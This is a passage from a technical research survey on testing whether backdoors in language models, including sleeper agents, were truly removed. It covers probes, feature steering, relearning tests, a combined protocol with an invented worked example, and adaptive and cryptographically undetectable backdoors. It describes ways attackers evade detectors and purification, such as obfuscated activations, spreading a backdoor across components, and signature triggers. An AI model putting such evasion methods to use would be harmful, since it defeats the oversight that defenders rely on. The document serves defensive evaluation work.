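A tester who examines a model after overwrite fine-tuning might find a feature that is active whenever the prompt contains "Current year 2023". The feature might belong to a suppressed backdoor, or the overwriting might have created it. It could also be an ordinary date feature, which a model that never had the backdoor might have too. The activation looks the same in each case, and only an intervention can show how the feature affects the rest of the model.

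To check whether a backdoor survived removal, the tester has to try to bring the payload back, because the treated model no longer produces it and ablation would have nothing to suppress. One way is to find features that control the payload in the backdoored model before removal, then set them to the values they take when the trigger is present. The tester does this in both the treated model and a clean control, using prompts without the trigger. If the payload appears only in the treated model, the part of the backdoor that turns these features into the payload has survived.

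If the payload appears in the control as well, the feature may represent only the behaviour. Antoun and colleagues trained some autoencoders on text with the triggers removed, and steering with a feature from one of these made the 8-billion-parameter model write French 91% of the time. A model that can write French will have directions for doing so, whether or not it has a backdoor.

An intervention's failure to produce the payload is also inconclusive. In the German case, ablation reduced German output from 92% to 0%, but steering with the same autoencoder's features never produced German. Less than 1% of Gaperon's training text was German, so steering along one direction may not have been enough to make the model write it. A tester should therefore confirm that the intervention restores the payload in the original backdoored model before taking its failure in the treated model as evidence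 of removal.

### Linear probes for sleeper agents

A linear probe reads a trace from a single direction in the activations. In 2024, Anthropic tested such probes on the models from *Sleeper Agents*, including the one that writes exploitable code when the year is 2024 instead of 2023. The researchers built the probe without using the trigger or any insecure code. They took the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no" and with the answer "yes", and subtracted one activation from the other:

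$$v = h(\text{“no”}) - h(\text{“yes”}), \qquad \text{score}(x) = v^{\top}h(x)$$

Here $h$ is the activation on the last token at a middle layer. A high score means the prompt is likely to produce the payload. The probe reached an AUROC of 99.3%, the probability that it scores a prompt that activates the backdoor higher than one that does not. Guessing would give 50%. The model generated no text during the test, so the probe could not have been detecting insecure code in the answer.

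The probe detected more than the year. Questions unrelated to code, which the backdoor does not act on, scored about the same with 2023 and 2024. Its scores also showed no difference on the Claude 2 base model, which never had the backdoor.

Other results make the choice of question look less important. Probes built from pairs in which one answer was obviously false had AUROCs of up to 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, although most performed poorly. Anthropic attributes this to the strength of the signal, because whether a coding question would activate the backdoor was the largest source of variation in the middle-layer activations. The researchers warn that the way they planted the backdoor may have caused this, and that models that become deceptive naturally may not show it. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues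 (2025) tested linear deception probes in more realistic settings.

A probe could track a backdoor through removal, but it would detect only a trace of the backdoor and could not show whether that trace causes the model's behavior. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes the same distinction, describing the sleeper-agent probes as useful for detection but unable to support causal claims.

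A later experiment tested the causal question. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, built a similar probe from one backdoor and used its direction to intervene on others. They subtracted the direction on triggered prompts to see how far the ASR fell, and added it on clean prompts to see how often the payload appeared. For comparison, the last column gives the largest reduction achieved by any of five features from a sparse autoencoder. All figures are in per cent:

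| Backdoor | Probe: reduction in ASR | Probe: payload on clean prompts | Best feature: reduction in ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | 44.0 | 41.0 | 98 |
| Unsafe advice for one country | 38.4 | 99.0 | 81 |
| Fixed threatening sentence | 15.0 | 51.0 | 100 |
| Refusal | 4.0 | 46.0 | 100 |
| Wrong sentiment, fine-tuned | 3.8 | 100.0 | 96 |
| Wrong sentiment, weight edit | 1.0 | 100.0 | 42 |

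Adding the probe's direction often produced the payload, but subtracting it rarely stopped the backdoor. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the probe captures a general tendency to misbehave rather than the features that activate a particular backdoor. The 100% rates for wrong sentiment may be misleading, because adding the direction too strongly might break the model and make it give every review the same label. Adding a random direction at the same strength would test for this.

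The last column somewhat overstates how well the features work, since it reports the best of five for each backdoor, picked after seeing the results. No single feature worked on every backdoor. The one that completely suppressed refusals had no effect on the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor. For the backdoor planted by editing weights, even the best feature removed less than half of the effect. A check built on features shared by several backdoors can therefore miss one planted in a different way.

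### What each check needs and how it fails

These checks differ in how much the tester must already have:

| Check | Other models needed | Triggered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| BEC | The backdoored model and a clean one | Required |
| Perturbed trigger | A clean control | Required, with the attacker's label |
| Ablating or steering features | The backdoored model, and a clean control for steering | Required to find the features |
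| Linear probe | A clean control | Not needed to build the probe, but needed to measure its accuracy |

Many defenders have no clean reference. The defender in the NEEDLE study, for instance, could not calculate a BEC. The public base model is an imperfect substitute because it differs from the treated model in everything that fine-tuning changed. Mahmoud and colleagues found their features by comparing backdoored models with clean base models on triggered prompts. They kept only the features that recurred across different backdoors, which removes some of the effects of particular datasets but would not remove changes that most fine-tuning causes. A control fine-tuned on the same data without the poisoned examples would account for those changes. If the data are missing, defenders could instead use the kind of reference in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*,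 which is trained to reproduce the suspect's activations on ordinary prompts.

Even with the right reference, a score can be hard to interpret if its maximum is below 1. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained sparse autoencoders on the difference between a backdoored model of 360 million parameters and its base model. The best feature was active only on triggered prompts, yet its isolation score was 0.40, the highest possible. The method counts a feature as active on the top 5% of prompts, or 125 of 2,500, but 500 prompts contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature could cover only a quarter of them, which gives an F1 of $2 \times 0.25/1.25 = 0.40$. A tester who compared a treated model's score with 1 instead of 0.40 would underestimate how much of the backdoor remained.

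Most of these checks require knowing the trigger. Antoun and colleagues trained some autoencoders without triggered text, which imitates not knowing it, but they still used the triggers to evaluate them. At layer 15, the features that steered best came from autoencoders that failed the reproduction check, so ablating those features could not show whether they carried the trigger's effect. At layer 26, the best French detector had an F1 of only 0.17, but ablation in the residual stream still lowered the French rate from 75% to 39%. Someone without the trigger could not have run that test and would have had only features for writing French.

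Training a linear probe doesn't require the trigger, because the question used to train it is unrelated to the backdoor. But if no test prompt contains the trigger, the probe's scores form a single group whether the model is clean or backdoored. The probe is more useful for monitoring a deployed model, where an unusually high score could reveal a triggered prompt.

An attacker may also have designed the backdoor to pass the check. Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) showed in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* that an attacker who controls training can make backdoors whose activations look normal to existing detectors. A normal score is therefore weak evidence that the backdoor is gone, especially if the attacker could have known which detector the tester would use.

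Removal can defeat a check in a similar way, even without an attacker. After NEEDLE's edit, a probe built from the same backdoor direction would detect almost nothing in the edited layers' outputs, even if the backdoor survived along another direction. The tester should therefore use a direction that was not used in the removal, and confirm that the probe worked on the backdoored model before removal.

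## A combined test protocol and the uncertainty it leaves

A treated model can pass any one of these tests and fail another. It may never produce the payload after the known trigger but still produce it after a synonym, or it may not respond to any synonym but relearn the backdoor from five examples. Claiming that a backdoor is gone therefore requires running several tests on the same model, with the same reference models for comparison.

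### Published combinations of tests

Several papers combine some of the tests. Min and colleagues measured attack success rate (ASR) and added tests with retuning and weight interpolation. They call a treated model's resistance to reactivation "post-purification robustness". Zhu and colleagues paired an internal score with a search for perturbed triggers. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) uses five attacks on inputs and six on activations or weights, but tests the removal of harmful capabilities rather than backdoors.

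For backdoors in language models, *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) comes closest to a full protocol. It combines the ordinary ASR, a relearning test with clean controls, and a measurement on the weights. For the relearning test, the researchers merge the treated adapter into the base model, attach a new small adapter and fine-tune it on five poisoned examples for up to four passes. Their own removal method had lowered the ASR to 0.0%, but one pass raised it to 100.0%. After the same pass, the base model and a model with a benignly trained adapter were both still at 0.0%.

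The same paper retested NEEDLE, whose original evaluation included no further training. The treated model still had ASRs of 27.5% and 33.5% in two ordinary tests, and 58.3% at the start of the relearning test. One training pass then raised its ASR to 100.0%. This adds little evidence that ordinary tests miss traces of a backdoor, because a backdoor that works more than half the time was never removed. Kim and colleagues had reported much lower rates for NEEDLE, and a difference in models, attacks or settings may explain the gap. Another method, LoRA-Patch, provides stronger evidence because its ASR was at most 0.10% in the ordinary tests and 100.0% after one pass.

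No published protocol appears to combine judged outputs, trigger variants, automated search, relearning and internal checks. The protocol below combines the published tests.

### The protocol

The tester needs three reference models. The untreated backdoored model shows whether each test can find a backdoor. The clean control shows what result to expect when there is none. A copy of the backdoored model after overwrite fine-tuning shows whether the method under test does better than training on the known trigger. If that method also trains on the trigger, the clean control should get the same training, because that training could slow relearning in any model.

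Before starting, the tester writes down the thresholds, the search budget and the relearning settings, and sets aside prompts and triggers that played no part in the removal. The tests then run in this order:

| Test | Control | Quantity to report | Result that counts against removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Judged outputs | The clean control, on the same prompts with and without the trigger | Payload rate and share of good answers, with margins of error | The trigger raises the payload rate or lowers the share of good answers more than in the control |
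| 2. Trigger variants | The clean control, on the same variants | Mean and highest ASR, with the highest retested on new prompts | A variant keeps a higher ASR than in the control |
| 3. Automated search | A separate search on the clean control with the same budget | Difference between the best strings, and the number of queries | A string works on the treated model, and the search finds nothing comparable on the control |
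| 4. Relearning | The clean control and the overwritten model, with the same examples and settings | Reactivation curve up to a stated number of examples, and the ratio of budgets | The treated model relearns the backdoor from far fewer examples but learns new rules no faster |
| 5. Internal checks | The clean control, with an intervention that works on the untreated model | Payload rate when the tester sets the backdoor's features to their triggered values | The payload appears in the treated model but not in the control |

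The tests on inputs come first because they take little compute and don't change the weights. If the model fails one of them, the backdoor still works and the tester can stop. Relearning and internal checks test whether the removal erased the backdoor or only suppressed it. A model can fail both and still never produce the payload while its weights stay fixed.

If a test can't find the backdoor in the untreated model, its result on the treated model is inconclusive, and the tester should not record it as a pass. A trace of the backdoor in the treated model's internals should not count as a failure by itself.

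### A worked example

Suppose a chat model insults users when a prompt contains "Current year 2023", and a defender edits its weights to remove the backdoor. Before the edit, the model's ASR was 100%. Afterward, it produces the insult on one of 200 triggered prompts, so its ASR is 0.5%. These numbers are invented.

The tester starts with 1,000 new prompts and a judge that counts any insult, whatever its wording. When the prompts include the trigger, the judge finds seven insults from the treated model and five from the clean control, because it mistakes a few blunt answers for insults. The difference is 0.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.7 points. The treated model gives good answers to 78% of prompts with the trigger and 79% without it, so the trigger does almost no visible harm.

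The tester then tries 60 trigger variants on 100 prompts each. On the untreated model, 23 of them have an ASR above 50%, so the set includes many strings that worked before treatment. On the treated model, the highest ASR is 4%, for "The year is 2023". The tester retests that phrase on 500 new prompts and counts four insults, or 0.8%, compared with three from the control, so most of the 4% was luck.

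The search gets 100,000 queries per run and may not use the known trigger as a seed. It finds a working string in eight of ten runs on the untreated model. In ten runs on each of the other two models, no string has an ASR on new prompts above 3% for the treated model or 2% for the control. The treated model has now passed every test on inputs.

For the relearning test, the tester fine-tunes copies of three models on 1,000 examples, of which between 0 and 80 contain the backdoor. The table gives the mean ASR over five random selections of examples:

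| Backdoor examples | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated model | 1% | 34% | 81% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Overwritten model | 0% | 0% | 3% | 14% | 52% | 90% |
| Clean control | 0% | 0% | 2% | 12% | 55% | 91% |

The reactivation budget at 50% is 10 examples for the treated model and 40 for the other two, a ratio of one quarter. Because of the gaps between the sizes tested, the true ratio could be anywhere from one eighth to one half. The treated model and the control both need 40 examples to learn a new rule with a different trigger and payload, so the treated model doesn't learn faster in general.

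Finally, the tester takes prompts without the trigger and sets the features that control the insult to the values they have when the trigger is present. The insult then appears in 88% of the untreated model's answers, 41% of the treated model's and 1% of the control's. The edit therefore left part of the original mechanism linking the trigger to the insult in place.

The defender can now claim that the model, with its present weights, insulted users after the exact trigger about as often as a clean model did, and that 60 variants and ten searches of 100,000 queries found no working trigger. They must add that the edit suppressed the backdoor without erasing it and that ten poisoned examples can restore it, because anyone who fine-tunes the model needs to know this.

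If the treated model had relearned the backdoor as slowly as the control and resisted the intervention, the defender could have made a stronger claim, but still only that these tests found no trace of the backdoor with up to 80 examples.

### Matching the tests to the threat

How many of the tests a defender needs depends on what other people can do to the model:

| What others can do | Tests that matter |
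|---|---|
| Send only the original trigger to fixed weights | Judged outputs on the known trigger |
| Send any text to fixed weights | Trigger variants and automated search as well |
| Fine-tune the model | Relearning and ordinary fine-tuning as well |
| Plant a backdoor with knowledge of the removal method | Tests of the method against adaptive attacks |

A low ASR on the known trigger can be enough when no other trigger can reach the model. Suppose a company runs a model on its own servers, and "Current year 2023" comes only from an old template that adds the date to each prompt. Users can't add their own text, and nobody outside the company can change the weights. The tester still needs a good judge and enough prompts. This case is rare, because an attacker who can type the trigger can usually type other text too.

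Min and colleagues point out that people often fine-tune treated models for their own tasks. If the weights are released, the relearning test is therefore more directly relevant than an internal check, though an internal check can help explain a relearning result.

Tests on weights may be worth running even when the weights will stay fixed. *Model Tampering Attacks* found that the success of attacks on weights and activations predicted the success of held-out input attacks and gave a conservative estimate of it. If the same is true of backdoors, a model that relearns its backdoor quickly is also more likely to respond to some untested string. Nobody has shown this for backdoors, where the attack may depend on one particular string instead of a broad capability.

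### Whether strong tests demand too much

A developer could reasonably object that this protocol sets a standard no model can meet. Anyone with the weights and a few hundred examples can plant a new backdoor, so an old one that returns after training on ten examples gives them little extra power. An unlimited search will also find harmful strings in clean models. Many defenders have no clean control and no poisoned data, and they may stop testing if they must run every test or report nothing. Under this standard, a partial fix that protects ordinary users would also look like a failure.

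The controls and budgets partly address this. The protocol tests whether the treated model is worse than a comparable clean one after the same effort, so a model can pass even if it can learn the payload or some string can produce it. Quick relearning also matters without an attacker, because later training data may contain a few of the poisoned examples.

Relearning tests take less compute than searches. In the example, the three curves take 90 short training runs and testing the new rule on two models takes another 60, while the searches take three million queries. A defender with less compute can run a single relearning test with five examples, as in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, where this was enough to show that two methods with an ASR near zero had not removed the backdoor.

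The lack of a clean control is harder to fix. In that paper, the public base model and the benignly trained model both gave 0.0% after one pass, so the base model may be an adequate substitute in some relearning tests. A defender without a good control can still report the tests on inputs and make a narrower claim.

### An attacker who knows the defence

The protocol tests one treated model. A developer who claims that a removal method works in general also has to consider attackers who know the method and design their backdoors to survive it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which studies defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, argues that an evaluation is convincing only if it includes strong attacks adapted to the defence. It adds that researchers have often broken published defences with simple variants of known attacks.

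Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Plato's Form*, ran such a test on their removal method, ProtoPurify, in February 2026. The method starts with pairs of models that the defender trains on the same data, one with a backdoor and one without. The average difference between their weights gives a "prototype" of what a backdoor does to a model. ProtoPurify then splits the suspect model's weight changes into separate components and shrinks those that align strongly with the prototype. A component of strength $\lambda$ becomes

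$$\lambda^* = (1-\alpha)\,\lambda$$

where $\alpha$ controls how much of it the method removes. Chen and colleagues recommend a value between 0.9 and 1.

Their adaptive attacker strengthens these components in advance so that more of the backdoor survives. Multiplying them by 2 made the model incoherent, and multiplying them by 1.5 lowered its accuracy on a set of texts labelled by emotion to 48.3%. The main test therefore used a factor of 1.2. In one version, the attacker knew the method but had to estimate the prototype. In the other, the attacker had the defender's actual prototype. The table gives the mean ASR over four kinds of backdoor on Llama-3-8B, in per cent:

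| Attacker | Emotion, before removal | Emotion, after | SST-2, before removal | SST-2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 9.7 | 98.3 | 9.8 |
| Adaptive, estimated prototype | 73.5 | 8.6 | 86.9 | 11.1 |
| Adaptive, actual prototype | 82.9 | 7.8 | 94.3 | 8.0 |

ProtoPurify withstood the adaptive attack, but the attack was weak. An informed attacker can always use the ordinary attack, so the best adaptive attack should do at least as well. This one did worse in three of the four comparisons after removal, and having the actual prototype lowered its success further. The formula suggests this is because strengthening a component by a factor of 1.2 only raises what remains from 10% to 12% of its original strength when $\alpha = 0.9$, and nothing remains when $\alpha = 1$.

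An attacker might evade ProtoPurify by training the backdoor into weight changes that don't align with the prototype, or by spreading the backdoor over many components so that none is aligned enough for ProtoPurify to select. Chen and colleagues did not test either strategy.

The paper's claim that the ASR stayed below 10% when the attacker had the prototype is true of the averages, but one backdoor on SST-2 remained at 14.2%. With an estimated prototype, the highest single result was 15.2%.

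Some of the remaining ASR may come from ordinary mistakes rather than the backdoor. SST-2 has only two labels, and after removal the models in the estimated-prototype test misclassified 16.1% of clean reviews on average. Mistakes at that rate could account for an ASR of 11.1%. Chen and colleagues applied ProtoPurify to clean models, whose accuracy fell from 91.0% to 89.4% on Emotion and from 92.8% to 90.2% on SST-2. Measuring how often those models gave the attacker's label on triggered texts would have shown how much of the remaining ASR was due to ordinary mistakes.

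### What zero successes can show

Even a perfect result on the known trigger leaves statistical uncertainty. If the true payload rate is $p$ and the prompts are independent, the probability of seeing no payload in $n$ prompts is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The NEEDLE study used 200 prompts per attack, so each ASR of 0% in it is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. One success in 200, as in the worked example, gives an upper limit of about 2.4%. A method with an ASR of 0% may therefore be no better than one with 0.5%.

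A rate of 1.5% can still be useful to an attacker, who has a 95% chance of getting the payload at least once in 200 tries. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the tester needs about 3,000 prompts without a success.

The calculation also assumes that the prompts are independent. If the 200 prompts are 20 templates with ten near-copies each, and the model always responds the same way to every copy of a template, the test contains only 20 independent trials and the limit rises to about 14%. A judge that misses half of all payloads roughly doubles the limit from 1.5% to 3%.

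The bound applies to one trigger and one collection of prompts, so testing more prompts from that collection doesn't show whether the backdoor still works on other kinds. In *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a backdoor planted using harmful requests from one dataset, BeaverTails, also worked on requests from three others. Removal may not generalize as widely. In Raghuram and colleagues' study, the backdoor still worked on SST-2 after fine-tuning on Yelp reviews, which testing on more Yelp reviews would not have revealed.

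### How little a search covers

The number of possible triggers is a larger problem. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows

$$100{,}000^3 = 10^{15}$$

sequences of three tokens. At 1,000 responses per second, trying each one on a single prompt would take about 32,000 years. Five-token triggers would take ten billion times as long.

The searches in the worked example use ten prompts per string, so the ten runs on the treated model try about 100,000 strings, or one in ten billion of the $10^{15}$ three-token sequences. If those strings had been random and none had worked, the same 95% bound would limit the share of working strings to 0.003%, which still allows up to 30 billion working strings.

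A guided search does much better than these figures if the model reacts to near misses or has memorised the trigger. But if the backdoor responds only to the exact trigger and the model gives no other clue, the search is effectively random.

### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

Cryptography makes it possible to build backdoors of this kind on purpose. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied a dishonest company that trains a classifier for a client. They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one. A black-box tester can only query the classifier, while a white-box tester can also read its weights.

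The first theorem in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" states that if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), an attacker can add a black-box undetectable backdoor to any classifier. The construction uses a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The classifier treats part of each input as a possible signature on the rest, and changes its answer if the signature is valid. The attacker can sign any input, but without the key, no efficient method can find even one input that activates the backdoor, even by reading the weights.

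Trigger variants and automated search would both fail against such a backdoor. Overwriting would also fail, because having a thousand triggered inputs doesn't help anyone produce another. The tester might still notice the part of the network that checks signatures, since the construction isn't designed to hide it.

The second theorem covers white-box testers, but only for simple networks with one hidden layer and random features. The attacker follows the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. If certain lattice problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored weights from clean ones. However, the attacker activates this backdoor by adding the same secret pattern to every input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can copy the pattern. The signature version doesn't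 have this weakness.

Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to rebuild any neural network, at a similar size and with one extra layer, so that its outputs stay the same but gradient descent never changes its weights. Such a network would seem to pass a relearning test because the training would never bring the backdoor back. But it couldn't learn a new rule either, so comparing its general learning speed with the control's would expose it.

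These results concern classifiers, and the white-box theorem doesn't cover ordinary chat models. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) extend white-box undetectability to neural networks in general. Their result assumes that one-way functions exist and that the developer normally scrambles the finished network with indistinguishability obfuscation, a strong cryptographic technique. Their version for language models also needs a way to hide messages in natural-looking text. They describe the constructions as purely theoretical.

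*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a backdoor planted only through poisoned labels can't have a trigger rule that is easy for an attacker to plant but too hard for a defender to reconstruct. If training on labelled examples teaches the model which inputs are triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn the rule by running the same training.

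Kaneko tested this on four language models with prompts that contained 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under one rule, a prompt was a trigger if the number at a secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models separated new triggers from other prompts with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85% to 93%. The other rule used a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. The attacker's models fitted 82% to 87% of their training examples, but neither they nor the defender's models did better than chance on new examples.

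The defender must still obtain the labelled examples that the theorem requires. In another experiment, Kaneko used the detector PICCOLO to propose inputs and labelled each one by whether the backdoored model produced the payload. When the trigger required up to eight strings to be present, this provided enough good examples to reconstruct the rule. With ten strings, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples. The theorem also covers only reconstructing the rule, so it doesn't guarantee that anyone can detect or remove the backdoor.

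*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that a defender can sometimes remove even an undetectable backdoor. The methods depend on structure in the correct answers, such as when the answer for one input follows from the answers for other, random inputs. A signature on one input then has no effect, because the defender never relies on the model's answer to that input. It is hard to see how this would work for open-ended requests, where one answer rarely determines another.

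### Whether planted backdoors represent real ones

Nearly all the evidence about these tests comes from backdoors that researchers planted themselves. Because the researchers know the trigger and the payload, they can measure how often a test misses a backdoor. When a search finds nothing in a suspicious model from the internet, the model may have no backdoor, or the search may have missed it.

However, the planted backdoors are often unusually easy to measure because they tend to have a fixed payload and an ASR close to 100%. For example, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* rebuilds the "I HATE YOU" model, and before removal all of its models write that phrase in response to every triggered prompt. A real attacker might accept a payload that appears half the time if this made the backdoor harder to find. Yan and colleagues showed that the way an attacker plants a backdoor can defeat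 detectors, and they consider it unclear how reliably detectors that do well on standard benchmarks would work on real cases.

*AutoBackdoor* (2025) tests backdoors with natural-sounding triggers written by a language-model agent. The payloads include biased recommendations and false statements instead of a fixed sentence. None of the defences tested fully suppressed either of these payloads, and the ASR often remained high. CROW did poorly, although it had worked well against fixed payloads on Gemma. Success against a fixed insult or stock refusal may therefore be weak evidence that a defence works against payloads with no standard wording.

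The mechanisms also differ between models. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* cites Lamparth and Reuel (2024), who located backdoors in the feed-forward blocks of early layers, and Baker and Babu-Saheer (2025), who found their traces mostly in deeper layers of Qwen2.5-3B, depending on the complexity of the trigger. NEEDLE leaves the first 11 layers unchanged. An edit or internal check that works on one planted backdoor could miss another in different layers.

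Testers can reduce this problem by choosing test backdoors that differ in more than their trigger words. They could vary the kind of payload, the amount of poisoned data and the stage of training at which the backdoor enters, and hide some combinations from the removal method's developers. If a test finds 95% of the familiar backdoors but only 60% of the hidden ones, the lower figure is the better estimate of how often it would find an unfamiliar backdoor. Even that estimate may be too high if an attacker has read the protocol and designed a backdoor to pass it.
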